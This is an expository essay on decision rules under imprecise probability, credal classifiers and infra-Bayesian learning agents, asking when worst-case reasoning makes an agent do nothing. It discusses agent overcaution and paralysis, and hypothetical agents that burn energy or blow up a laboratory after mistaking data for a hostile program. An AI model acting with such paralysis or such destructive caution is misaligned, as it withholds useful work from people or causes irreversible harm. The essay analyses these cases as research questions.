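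With $m = 1$, $G = 2$ and $L = 1{,}000$, Gamma-maximin permits the action only while doubt about the best guess is below about 0.1%, and minimax regret only while it is below about 0.2%. When the possible loss is far larger than the possible gain, the threshold for minimax regret is only about twice the threshold for Gamma-maximin. The Hurwicz rule can have a higher threshold, but only by giving the disaster less weight. A threshold about ten times that of Gamma-maximin requires a weight of about 0.1 on the lower expectation.

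### Regret with more than two options

Minimax regret can require doing nothing even when possible gains are larger than possible losses. In Elga's problem, where the agent may take bet A, take bet B or do nothing, the rules score the options as follows:

| Option | Regret | Probability of $H$ at which it arises | Hurwicz score at one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 15 | 0.8 | 3.75 |
| Bet B | 20 | 0.1 | 1.25 |
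| Do nothing | 12.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

Like Gamma-maximin, minimax regret selects doing nothing in this case. Each bet has high regret because it does badly exactly where the other bet does well.

If only bet A were available, its regret would be 5 and the regret of doing nothing would be 12.5, so the agent would take the bet. If only bet B were available, the regrets would be 7.5 and 10, so the agent would take B. It refuses both bets only when both are available. This is a serious defect for an agent that searches for possible actions, because finding another good action can stop it from acting. Gamma-maximin and the Hurwicz rule don't have this defect, since they score each option without reference to the others.

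Randomising helps, as it does with Gamma-maximin. The fair coin toss between the bets has a regret of 10, lower than that of doing nothing. The agent can reduce its regret further, to about 8.6, by taking A with probability 4/7 and B with probability 3/7.

The Hurwicz rule takes bet A when the weight on the lower expectation is one half, and does nothing only when that weight is above 5/7. But at one half, its scores here equal the expected values of the bets when the probability of $H$ is 45%, the midpoint of the range, so Elga's objection to betting on the midpoint applies. At one half, the rule is also indifferent between red and blue in Ellsberg's three-colour urn, where most people prefer red. Any weight above one half produces the usual preferences, so a designer can keep some aversion to unknown odds without considering only the worst case.

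### Troffaes's six options

Troffaes compares rules on one problem with six options, where the chance that a coin lands heads is between 0.28 and 0.7.

| Option | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Expected payoff | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
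| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Gamma-maximin, maximality, interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

In this problem too, minimax regret is no better than Gamma-maximin at avoiding inaction, because both select option 5, the certain payoff, which takes the place of the null action. Option 5 has a maximum regret of 0.53, since option 2 pays 2.88 on average when the chance of heads is 0.28, while the hedge, option 3, has a maximum regret of 0.60. The Hurwicz rule at one half selects the hedge, and it switches to option 5 only if the weight on the lower expectation is above 5/6.

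Troffaes points out that shrinking the credal set never makes the permissive rules keep more options. For example, if the chance of heads were known to lie between 0.45 and 0.6, the permissive rules would all keep only the hedge, and Gamma-maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule would select it too. When maximality keeps only one option, that option is better than each of the others under every distribution in the credal set, but a single recommendation from Gamma-maximin does not show that the evidence is good.

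### Rules that return a short list

When maximality permits many actions, a person may not have time to examine them all. Nakharutai and colleagues give an example in which an investor chooses among ten stocks and can put only lower and upper bounds on the probabilities of five economic scenarios. Maximality permits six of them. In another example, a classifier has to decide which of three labels apply to an item. Maximality permits all eight possible answers because the probability of each label could be above or below one half. If the evidence put one label's probability above one half, four answers would remain.

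One remedy is a rule that returns at most $k$ actions, where the user chooses $k$ in advance. The minimax version judges a list by the one action on it that has the least regret compared with everything left off. In the maximin version, each omitted action can be compared with a different action on the list. If $k$ is 1, both versions reduce to minimax regret, and the selected action is provably always maximal.

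Whether the agent may do nothing can depend on the length of the list. For Elga's bets, a list of one contains only doing nothing, while the best list of two contains only the two bets. Nakharutai and colleagues give a similar example with five actions, in which the best single action isn't on the best list of two. A designer who wants to keep inaction available, or to exclude it, therefore can't rely on the list to do so.

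They also tested the rules on random problems. In each of 500 runs, they drew 20 distributions over five states and generated 20 actions, six of which were maximal. The table gives the share of runs in which every action on the list was maximal.

| Length of list | Minimax version | Maximin version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 73.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 100% |
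| 6 | 44.0% | 100% |

A separate simulation used 100 runs for each setting and made the list exactly as long as the number of maximal actions. The maximin version proved in every run that it had found all the maximal actions. The minimax version did so in 54% of runs with two maximal actions, 33% with five and 28% with ten. The maximin version is the better filter, but its central step is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly for long lists.

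These are good tests of the lists, but they can't show how often maximality itself gives useful guidance, because the researchers fixed the number of maximal actions in advance. The stock example also lacks a tempting null action, since every stock has a positive payoff in every scenario.

Suppose the investor can also do nothing by holding cash for a guaranteed return. With the same payoffs and probability bounds, Gamma-maximin selects stocks until cash returns more than 57.6. The switch to cash comes at about 62.2 under the Hurwicz rule at one half and about 63.6 under minimax regret. Maximality and E-admissibility permit buying a stock until cash returns more than about 72.3. Between 57.6 and 72.3, maximality permits both cash and at least one stock. The rules disagree about whether to invest only in this range, because outside it the evidence is good enough for all of them to select stocks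 at lower cash returns and cash at higher ones.

### Evidence from credal classifiers

A credal classifier assigns an input to a class, such as a disease, using a set of distributions to represent its uncertainty. It may return several classes when the set doesn't single out one. This resembles an agent's failure to choose an action, but the resulting loss is usually different. A person can review an image that the classifier left undecided, so the loss from indecision is often modest and the same whatever the true class is. An agent that does nothing may lose far more in some states than in others, as when the doctor waits and the patient has an infection. Results from classifiers are therefore most relevant to agents that can hand a decision to someone else.

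How often a classifier should give a single answer depends on how much its users value an indefinite one. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, propose a way to find out. They use a common scoring formula in which a wrong answer scores 0 and a set of $n$ classes that includes the right one scores

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\theta + \frac{1-\theta}{n}\right).$$

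A correct single class scores 1, and a pair containing the correct class scores $(\theta+1)/4$. The parameter $\theta$ runs from 1, where such a pair is worth no more than a random guess between its two members, to 3, where it is worth as much as the exact answer. To find a user's $\theta$, the user compares results from two classifiers that would be equally good if $\theta$ were at the middle of the remaining range, and says which results are better. Each reply halves the range, so five replies narrow its width from 2 to about 0.06.

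In the worked example, $\theta$ is 2 and a correct pair scores 0.75. A classifier that always names one class and is right 80% of the time then scores the same as a cautious one that gives a correct single class in 65% of cases and a correct pair in 20%. If there are only two classes, the cautious classifier names a single class in 80% of cases and is right in about 81% of those. Per hundred cases, it gives 15 fewer correct single answers than the other classifier and five fewer wrong ones. A user who is content with that exchange thinks one error is as bad as three unnecessary refusals, which corresponds to a weight of 0.75 in the invented model of proposals. Asking people which exchanges they would accept could also help a designer choose a weight for the Hurwicz rule, if the harms are similar enough for people to compare them by counting.

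A classifier can hold back in this way without a credal rule. In *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) merge the predictions of many neural networks into one representative distribution, then return the set of classes with the highest expected score. With the formula above and $\theta$ at 2, this method returns a single class only if that class is more than three times as probable as the next. The set always includes the most probable class, so it contains the true class at least as often as a single best guess would be correct.

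Counting only single answers can also understate how often a classifier permits a useful action. In an example from Tran and colleagues, a drone looks for diseased plants and calls an expert to the farm. Even a wrong diagnosis has some value if it brings the right expert. By the same reasoning, a classifier that returns two possible diseases of the same plant gives the drone enough information to call the expert. Similarly, an agent with a wide credal set can act whenever one action is good under all the possibilities it can't tell apart.

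Holding back is useful only if the agent is uncertain in the cases it would have got wrong. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) built a text classifier that first judges simple concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. Five versions of the concept predictor each give a probability, and the lowest and highest form an interval. Mukherjee and colleagues propose automating cases with little uncertainty, collecting more data where the predictors disagree, sending ambiguous texts to people, and abstaining when a case has both problems.

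With the smallest language model tested, the classifier was 68.2% accurate on restaurant reviews, and disagreement between predictors had a rank correlation of 0.25 with errors. On a harder task with 28 emotions, accuracy was 45.3% and the correlation was only 0.09. For an ordinary ensemble of five networks, the correlations were slightly lower, at 0.20 and 0.06. The accuracy figures are for the average prediction, not for Gamma-maximin or maximality. But correlations this weak suggest that a system that abstained whenever its predictors disagreed would withhold many correct answers and still give many wrong ones. The invented model of proposals is more favourable to caution in this respect, because in it the true value always lies within the stated range.

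Gamma-maximin always gives a classifier a single prediction, but the prediction becomes less informative as the credal set widens. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to the worst losses instead of the average loss, and its credal sets widen when the training data contain few examples similar to the input. With no evidence, the set contains every distribution. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the rule then gives every class the same probability, which is a classifier's closest equivalent to doing nothing. In the paper's tests on medical images, the cautious predictions had a slightly higher average loss on clean images and a lower one on badly corrupted images.

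Another experiment, in which an agent drives a car to a target, is closer to the choice between acting and doing nothing. A short route crosses three hazardous cells and ends in a crash in about 27% of drives, but its average reward is higher than that of a longer, safe detour. The agent learns about the hazards only from a fixed set of records. If the cells are equally dangerous, each causes a crash in about one crossing in ten, so even with five recorded crossings of every cell, there is about a 21% chance that the records contain no crash.

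An agent that maximised expected reward always took the short route. Another agent tried to avoid the worst outcomes but trusted its best estimate of the crash probability, and it took the short route as long as it had no record of a crash. The agent with a credal set took the detour and never crashed. Its set contained every crash probability that gave the records at least a fixed fraction of the likelihood that the best estimate gave them. If that fraction is 5%, five safe crossings of a cell still leave crash probabilities of up to 45% in the set.

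This experiment is good evidence that worst-case choice can prevent accidents when data are scarce. But the safe alternative was a detour that still reached the target, so the agent lost only some average reward by being cautious. If its only alternative had been to stay where it was, the same caution could have kept it from moving at all.

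## Infra-Bayesian agents and where they apply the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning agents that the AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced in 2020. An agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which can be a credal set, and a prior that gives each hypothesis a probability. The agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, then averages the results using the prior.

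Proponents argue that this prevents the paralysis that one wide credal set can cause. The argument holds only in some cases, depending on what doing nothing is worth under the vaguest hypotheses and which doubts the designer includes in the prior.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

An ordinary Bayesian agent is generally guaranteed to learn to predict its environment only if one of its hypotheses describes that environment exactly. Kosoy explained in a 2021 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP that an agent in the real world can't meet this condition, because the world contains the agent, and the agent can compute only with hypotheses simpler than itself.

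*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the same problem for two players who each assume that the other's strategy comes from a known class. A strategy that learns to do well against every member of the class may not belong to the class itself, so if both players learn well, at least one may face an opponent whose strategy it had ruled out.

A Bayesian agent in this position still updates its probabilities and can become confident in something false. Kosoy told AXRP that such an agent in effect assigns probability one to the claim that the world is simple enough for it to compute. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this claim by using hypotheses that describe only some features of the world. In her example, the world is an endless sequence of bits, and one hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. The corresponding credal set contains every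 distribution under which the even bits are certain to be 0. The hypothesis can be true even if the odd bits follow a pattern that no computer could predict. An agent that learns this hypothesis can win bets on the even bits.

Assuming the worst within a hypothesis gives the agent a guarantee. If the true environment belongs to one of the credal sets, and the sets are of a kind the agent can learn, the agent will eventually do at least as well as the highest worst-case performance any policy can achieve over that set. An agent that assumed the best within each hypothesis would have no such guarantee.

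### Why updating needs an offset

A credal set is enough for an agent that chooses a complete policy at the start and never revisits it. Updating on observations is harder, as Kosoy and Appel show with a coin game. The agent sees how a fair coin has landed and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments determines its reward:

| Environment | Coin shows heads, agent says "heads" | Coin shows heads, agent says "tails" | Coin shows tails, agent says "heads" | Coin shows tails, agent says "tails" |
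|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, always saying "tails" has an expected reward of 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse. Matching the coin has an expected reward of 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse. Without randomising, the agent can't do better in the worst case than the 0.5 from always saying "tails".

Now suppose the coin shows heads. If the agent applies Bayes' rule to each environment separately and then looks at the worst case, it finds that either answer could earn 0, so it no longer has a reason to follow its plan. It no longer takes into account what it would have earned if the coin had shown tails, which was 1 in Copy and only 0.5 in Reverse. The plan was to say "tails" after heads to make up for the lower earnings in Reverse.

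Kosoy and Appel solve this by attaching two numbers to each probability distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent on this idea. They define a scaled measure with an offset as a distribution $\mu$ over possible histories, a scale $\lambda \ge 0$ and an offset $b \ge 0$. An infradistribution $\Psi$ is a set of these, and its lower expectation for a utility function $f$ is

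$$\underline{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{(\lambda\mu,\, b) \in \Psi} \big(\lambda E_\mu[f] + b\big).$$

An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

To update, the agent first removes from each measure the histories that the observation has ruled out. It then adds the utility it had expected from those histories to the offset. If $L$ is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others, and $g$ is the utility of each history, the step is

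$$(\lambda\mu,\ b) \ \longmapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b + \lambda E_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big).$$

In the coin game, heads had a probability of one half in both environments, so both scales fall to 0.5. If the agent would have said "tails" after tails, the offset is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse. Saying "heads" is worth 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The lower expectations are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the toss, so the agent keeps to its plan.

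The two always agree, because the update moves value from the expectation to the offset without changing the total. The agent then shifts and rescales all the measures together, so that constant utilities of 0 and 1 have lower expectations of 0 and 1, respectively. In the game, this means subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.5. The two answers now score 0 and 0.5, in the same order as before.

The scale matters more when the distributions disagree about how likely the observation was. Suppose one distribution gave it a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%. Their scales fall to 0.5 and 0.01, so the agent's next action makes little difference to its total under the second distribution. Without an offset, that distribution would look like the worst case just because its total is so small. The offset adds back the value from the other 99% of its histories.

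Unlike Bayes' rule, this update depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done if events had gone differently, as Kosoy explained on AXRP. If the agent in the coin game would have said "heads" after tails, the offsets are 0 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse, and "heads" becomes the better answer after heads too. Designers who want a guarantee calculated in advance need the agent to follow the policy that the guarantee describes, so an agent that has seen heads must still take into account what it would have said after tails. Any excessive caution in that policy also remains after the update.

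### A weighted mixture and a Knightian union

An infra-Bayesian agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. In a weighted mixture, it takes one measure from each hypothesis and averages them using the prior. The lower expectation of the mixture is the weighted average of the separate lower expectations:

$$\underline{E}_{\text{mixture}}[f] = \sum_i w_i\, \underline{E}_i[f].$$

A Knightian union combines the measures from all the hypotheses into one set without weights, so its lower expectation is the lowest of the hypotheses' separate lower expectations.

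Suppose the champagne producer has two hypotheses about his new wine. Under the first, the chance that drinkers like it is between 0.4 and 0.6, so launching has a lower expectation of 1. The second is complete ignorance, under which launching has a lower expectation of −5. If he weights them 90% and 10%, launching scores 0.4 and he goes ahead. If he combines them in a Knightian union, launching scores −5 and he does nothing.

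The prior helps, but it can't rule out paralysis. A mixture of one best-guess distribution with weight $1-\varepsilon$ and complete ignorance with weight $\varepsilon$ is exactly an epsilon-contamination set, so Gamma-maximin's threshold for $\varepsilon$ still applies. When the possible loss is very large, even a tiny weight on complete ignorance makes the agent do nothing.

Proponents also reply that hypotheses of complete ignorance don't affect the choice. If an agent is doomed under some hypothesis whatever it does, that hypothesis lowers every action's score by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The agent therefore chooses as though one of its other hypotheses were true. This argument holds only if doing nothing is as dangerous as everything else. If the producer might be ruined even without launching, complete ignorance gives both options a worst case of −5. Launching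 then scores 0.4 and doing nothing scores −0.5. He launches if he gives any positive weight to the more informative hypothesis.

If doing nothing is worth 0 in every state, complete ignorance still affects the choice, because it counts against launching but not against doing nothing. The producer then launches only if the weight on complete ignorance is below one sixth. The proponents' picture of complete ignorance is more natural, since someone who knows nothing about the world presumably doesn't know what will happen if they do nothing. But a designer who compares each action with inaction state by state, as in ARIA's sample specification, restores the advantage of doing nothing.

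### The meteor

In an online discussion of the theory, the difference between a union and a mixture came up through the example of an agent choosing between slot machines while a meteor might kill it. Suppose playing the best machine is worth 10 if there is no meteor, and every option is worth 0 if there is one. With full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor, every option has a lower expectation of 0, so the agent has no reason to play well or to play at all. With a prior that gives the meteor a probability of 5%, every option's score is 95% of its value without the meteor, so the agent plays as it would if there were no meteor.

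Another participant pointed out that some actions keep their value even if a meteor is coming, such as saying goodbye to one's family. The numbers in the table are invented:

| Option | No meteor | Meteor | Score with Knightian uncertainty | Score with a 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play all day | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Make a short call, then play | 9.98 | 1 | 1 | 9.53 |
| Spend the day on goodbyes | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.95 |

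With Knightian uncertainty, the agent would spend every day of its life on goodbyes. With the prior, it makes a short call and then plays, because it loses almost nothing by calling if no meteor comes. It would spend the day on goodbyes only if it gave the meteor a probability above about 87%. This seems sensible, and it shows how a prior can allow for a disaster without making the agent plan its whole day around it.

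A harder case from the same discussion involves a hypothesis under which the environment can do more harm when it contains more energy. Under this hypothesis, the agent should burn as much energy as possible so that nothing can use the energy against it. With a prior, the agent burns energy only if

$$q\,G > (1-q)\,c,$$

where $q$ is the weight on this hypothesis, $G$ is the benefit of burning energy if it is true, and $c$ is the cost if the world is normal. If $G$ and $c$ are equal, the hypothesis needs a weight above one half. If $G$ is a thousand times $c$, a weight of 0.1% is enough. Kosoy and Appel limit utility to a range from 0 to 1, which puts a ceiling on $G$. But if that range has to include human extinction, the gains and losses of an ordinary day may take up only a tiny part of it, and the ratio can still be enormous.

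### Who decides where the prior ends

An agent that might be hit by a meteor behaves very differently depending on whether its designer models the risk with a probability or with Knightian uncertainty. The infra-Bayesian rule of thumb is to assume the worst only about things the agent can never learn. One critic objected that in the worst case he would have a stroke in the next few seconds, and that he didn't plan his life around it. A defender of the theory replied that one of the agent's hypotheses can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and that the agent would learn that this hypothesis is true and plan accordingly.

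This reply assumes that somebody has put the hypothesis on the list. Another critic imagined an agent that understands most of physics but has Knightian uncertainty about one kind of particle. When data from an experiment on the particle reach a badly secured computer, the agent might treat them as a hostile program and blow up the laboratory. Defenders answer that an infra-Bayesian agent starts with a prior rather than Knightian uncertainty about everything. But the laboratory is safe only if the prior gives enough weight to hypotheses under which the particle isn't hostile, and how much is enough depends on how bad the imagined attack would be.

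It is also unclear what could justify exact probabilities for the hypotheses. The agent uses credal sets because it can't describe the world exactly, so it is strange to expect it to assign exact probabilities to those sets. One answer is that designers start with a prior that favours simple descriptions of the world but takes too much computation to use. They then replace each description with a credal set that keeps only the parts an agent can handle. The weight on each hypothesis expresses how much the designers care about good performance under it, and they can care less about complicated hypotheses because those are harder to learn.

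That is a reasonable way to build a learning system, but it makes the weights partly a design choice, so Levi's complaint about arbitrary probabilities also applies to them. Designers can replace the prior with a set of priors, but the agent then assumes the worst case over that set too, and a wide set can bring back the paralysis.

Another objection is that the worst case may leave out some bad outcomes. One critic interprets the imaginary opponent in worst-case reasoning as the general tendency toward disorder, and points out that some states are worse than disorder. A minefield left over from a war is worse than an empty wasteland, and a random disturbance might improve the minefield. The worst case is defined by the lowest expected utility in the set, not by disorder, so a designer can include the minefield. But if the designer assumes that nothing is worse than a wasteland, the agent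 has no guarantee about minefields and no reason to guard against them.

The same critic finds the theory too pessimistic, because he expects things he can't control to bring some good luck along with the bad. For example, if an agent knows nothing about the answer key to a quiz with five options per question, any fixed set of answers could score zero. The agent can secure an average of 20% by randomising, as it could with Elga's bets. However, Kosoy and Appel treat a random number generator as part of the environment, so the generator might be biased or might influence other events. The agent can therefore rely on it only under hypotheses in which it is fair and independent of the answer key.

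Designers who find worst-case payoffs too pessimistic can also use the offset to build in a different rule. Let $V_p$ be the expected utility of the best action under distribution $p$, and let $K$ be the largest $V_p$ in the credal set. If each distribution has a scale of 1 and an offset of $K - V_p$, an action's lower expectation is

$$\min_{p \in C}\big(E_p[u_a] + K - V_p\big) = K - R(a),$$

where $R(a)$ is the action's maximum regret. Maximising this lower expectation is the same as minimising maximum regret. The agent's hypotheses now depend on its utility function, which is unusual for beliefs, but it means that infra-Bayesianism doesn't commit a designer to Gamma-maximin.

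### The interval bandit

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on bandit problems, in which it repeatedly chooses which of two slot-machine arms to pull. They first checked that, with only one measure in its infradistribution, the agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. They also tried it on a version of Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box and leave a visible $1. The agent correctly left the $1 when the predictor was more than 55% accurate. It knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the Newcomb experiment isn't evidence about worst-case choice.

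In the interval bandit, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Something unknown, possibly an adversary, picks new probabilities within these ranges before every round. The lower expectations are 0.3 and 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, even if arm 1 pays more often for a thousand rounds.

Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its probability as soon as the agent switched. They are right for this problem, where past rewards carry no information about future ones. But the agent doesn't learn because of the hypothesis they gave it. If its prior also included the hypothesis that each arm has a fixed probability, it could learn from a thousand good rounds.

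The experiment isn't strong evidence against Bayesian agents, because the ones it tested were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would pull arm 2, as the infra-Bayesian agent does. Pulling arm 2 loses at most 0.3 per round compared with the best choice, which happens when arm 1 has a reward probability of 0.7 and arm 2 has one of 0.4. An agent that always pulls arm 1 could lose 0.5 per round.

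The interval bandit also has no null action. Suppose each pull subtracted 0.5 from the reward and the agent could decline to play. Arm 2 would have a lower expectation of −0.1, so the infra-Bayesian agent would decline, although the midpoint of the arm's range is a gain of 0.1. Past rewards can't change its choice in this problem, so it would never play.

### The trap bandit

Their other bandit allows some learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the arm that pays more often is also a trap that occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays more often but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior over both.

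Aryal and colleagues measured regret as the expected shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows everything about the world. "Greedy" agents always choose the arm that currently looks best:

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
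| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

They also tested Bayesian agents that explore by picking a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acting on it. In mostly risky worlds, these agents had a median regret of 28.8 with the correct prior and 595.2 with the wrong one, so exploring did little to correct a bad prior.

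These figures fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time an agent pulls the trapped arm. Pulling that arm yields 9.6 less reward on average than pulling the other, so in a typical risky world the infra-Bayesian agent pulls it once and then avoids it. The Bayesian with the wrong prior pulls it more than 60 times. In a safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent avoids the arm with the higher reward for the same reason, although there is no trap. It pulls the worse arm about 99 times and loses 0.4 in reward each time.

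So a cautious agent earns about 39 less than an agent that expects safety if the world is safe, and about 600 more if it is risky. Which agent does better on average depends on how common risky worlds are. Suppose an agent knows which arm pays more often and assigns probability $\alpha$ to a risky world. On a single pull it expects $0.7 - 10\alpha$ from the better-paying arm and 0.3 from the other, so it should avoid the better-paying arm if $\alpha$ is above 4%. A Bayesian who expected one world in twenty to be risky would therefore start out as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. Worst-case choice had a large advantage in this experiment because the losing Bayesian expected 1% of worlds to be risky when the true share was 99%.

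The medians for mostly safe worlds slightly overstate how much regret caution adds, because they leave out the one world in a hundred that is risky. That world adds about 6 to the Bayesian agent's average regret. The average is still far below 39.6, so in this setting the infra-Bayesian agent takes on much more regret for protection it rarely needs.

Neither bandit tests whether an infra-Bayesian agent would stop acting altogether, because the agent has to pull an arm in every round, and in the trap bandit its cautious choice still yields an average reward of 0.3. A test of paralysis would need an option to decline and the possibility that every arm is a trap. The program also handles only a small number of hypotheses and outcomes, and each round starts afresh, so no action can close off later options. Aryal and colleagues report that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the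 number of rounds.

### What an agent can learn in imprecise bandits

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves stronger mathematical results for a related problem. An agent repeatedly chooses among arms, each with its own credal set over outcomes, but doesn't know which credal set belongs to which arm. In every round, an adversary can pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. The credal sets stay the same, so the agent can learn about them even though the adversary may pick a different distribution each time.

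In one of her examples, an algorithm sets the traffic lights in a town where people drive to the beach or the cinema. The average number of leisure trips is constant but unknown. The split between the two roads can change daily with the weather, the films on offer or even the lights themselves. The algorithm can learn the average, then looks for the settings that work best under the worst possible split.

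Kosoy measures regret against an agent that knows the true credal sets but not the adversary's choices. If $V^*$ is the best lower expectation such an agent could secure in one round, regret over $N$ rounds is

$$N V^* - E\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\Big],$$

where $r_n$ is the reward in round $n$ and the adversary does its worst. She calls this a "weaker notion of regret" and describes it as the price of making weaker assumptions. Common alternatives compare the learner with the arm that has the highest average reward, or with the single arm that would have done best against the adversary's actual choices.

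The choice of benchmark changes what counts as a failure. In the interval bandit, $V^*$ is 0.4 per round, so an agent that always pulls arm 2 has no regret by Kosoy's measure, even if arm 1's average reward is 0.7 throughout. Similarly, if doing nothing has the best worst case under the true credal sets, an agent that never acts has no regret. A proof of low regret therefore shows that the agent learns to act as a well-informed but equally cautious agent would, but not that it will be useful.

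Another of her examples comes closer to a choice between acting and doing nothing. Every month, a doctor chooses doses of several drugs for a patient with three symptoms, and each dose can be zero. The doctor knows from studies how the drugs affect two of the symptoms, apart from some unknown facts about the individual patient. Nobody can predict the third symptom, so the doctor plans for its worst pattern. But the third symptom is just as unpredictable without treatment, so this uncertainty doesn't automatically favour prescribing nothing. As with the meteor, the effect of the uncertainty on the choice depends on whether it threatens every option.

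For both examples, Kosoy proves that regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, total regret is about 10 times as large and the average shortfall per round is about a tenth as large. Her thesis doesn't show that a computer could run the algorithm in a reasonable time.

Kosoy and Pathak call these problems robust bandits and identify a special case in which a polynomial-time algorithm achieves the square-root rate and no algorithm can do substantially better. In this case, the arms and the average outcomes both lie within balls in ordinary space, the reward is a linear function of the two, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link the arm to the average outcome. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so an efficient exact method for them is unlikely to exist.

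A simpler and slower-learning algorithm in the paper shows how a learner can plan for the worst case and still explore. It keeps an estimate of which average outcomes are possible for each arm, and the estimate starts out too narrow. If the estimate contains no possible outcome for some arm, the algorithm tries that arm. Otherwise it picks the arm with the best worst case under the estimate, and it widens the estimate when the results don't fit. The algorithm is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic only about what the adversary will do within that hypothesis. If we ignore constants and logarithms, its regret over a million rounds would be about 10,000, compared with about 1,000 at the square-root rate.

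This optimism is tolerable in a bandit problem because a bad round doesn't affect later rounds. The guarantees also weaken as the range of possible rewards grows, so an arm that might lose 1,000 makes the losses during learning much larger. Kosoy told AXRP that learning theorists usually assume an agent can't do itself irreversible harm. An agent that could destroy something irreplaceable on its first try would need a different justification for exploring.

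## Whether learning more ends the paralysis

An agent whose credal set is too wide for it to act can try to narrow the set by gathering evidence. This works well when the agent can easily and safely repeat the same trial many times. It fails completely if the set contains every distribution. It can also fail when the agent doesn't know what an observation means for its decision, or when the experiments are dangerous.

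### Walley's model for repeated trials

Suppose the champagne producer sells the new wine town by town, and assumes that every town has the same unknown chance of liking it. Peter Walley designed a credal set for repeated trials of this kind, the imprecise Dirichlet model. Hutter (2009), in *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains that an ordinary Bayesian prior works like a number $s$ of imaginary observations, or pseudo-observations, divided among the possible outcomes in fixed proportions. Walley fixes $s$ but allows every possible division. If $n_i$ of $n$ real trials had outcome $i$, the probability that the next trial has that outcome lies in the interval

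$$\left[\frac{n_i}{n+s},\ \frac{n_i+s}{n+s}\right].$$

After $n$ trials, the width of the interval is $s/(n+s)$. It is 1 before the first trial, and with $s = 2$ it falls to about 0.17 after ten trials and 0.02 after a hundred. Walley suggests a value of $s$ between 1 and 2.

For predicting the next trial, this is an epsilon-contamination set. The best guess is the observed frequencies, and $\varepsilon$ is $s/(n+s)$, so it shrinks as data arrive. Gamma-maximin acts if $\varepsilon$ is below $m/(m+L)$, where $m$ is now the action's expected utility under the observed frequencies and $L$ is its worst loss. Putting the two together, the agent acts once

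$$n > \frac{sL}{m}.$$

For the wine, $L$ is 5, and $m$ is 2.5 if half of the towns so far have liked it. With $s = 2$, the producer needs more than four trials. After six towns, three of which liked the wine, the chance that the next one will like it is at least 3/8, and the lower expectation of selling there is 0.625.

The agent needs far more trials when failure is rare but disastrous. Suppose a machine gains 1 each time it works and loses 1,000 each time it fails. If it never fails in testing, the agent needs 2,001 trials before it will run the machine. One failure raises the number to 3,002, and each further failure adds 1,001. This much testing isn't excessive, since the machine is worth running only if it fails less than once in 1,001 uses. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the failure rate would need 1,000 trials without a failure, so here caution only roughly doubles the testing.

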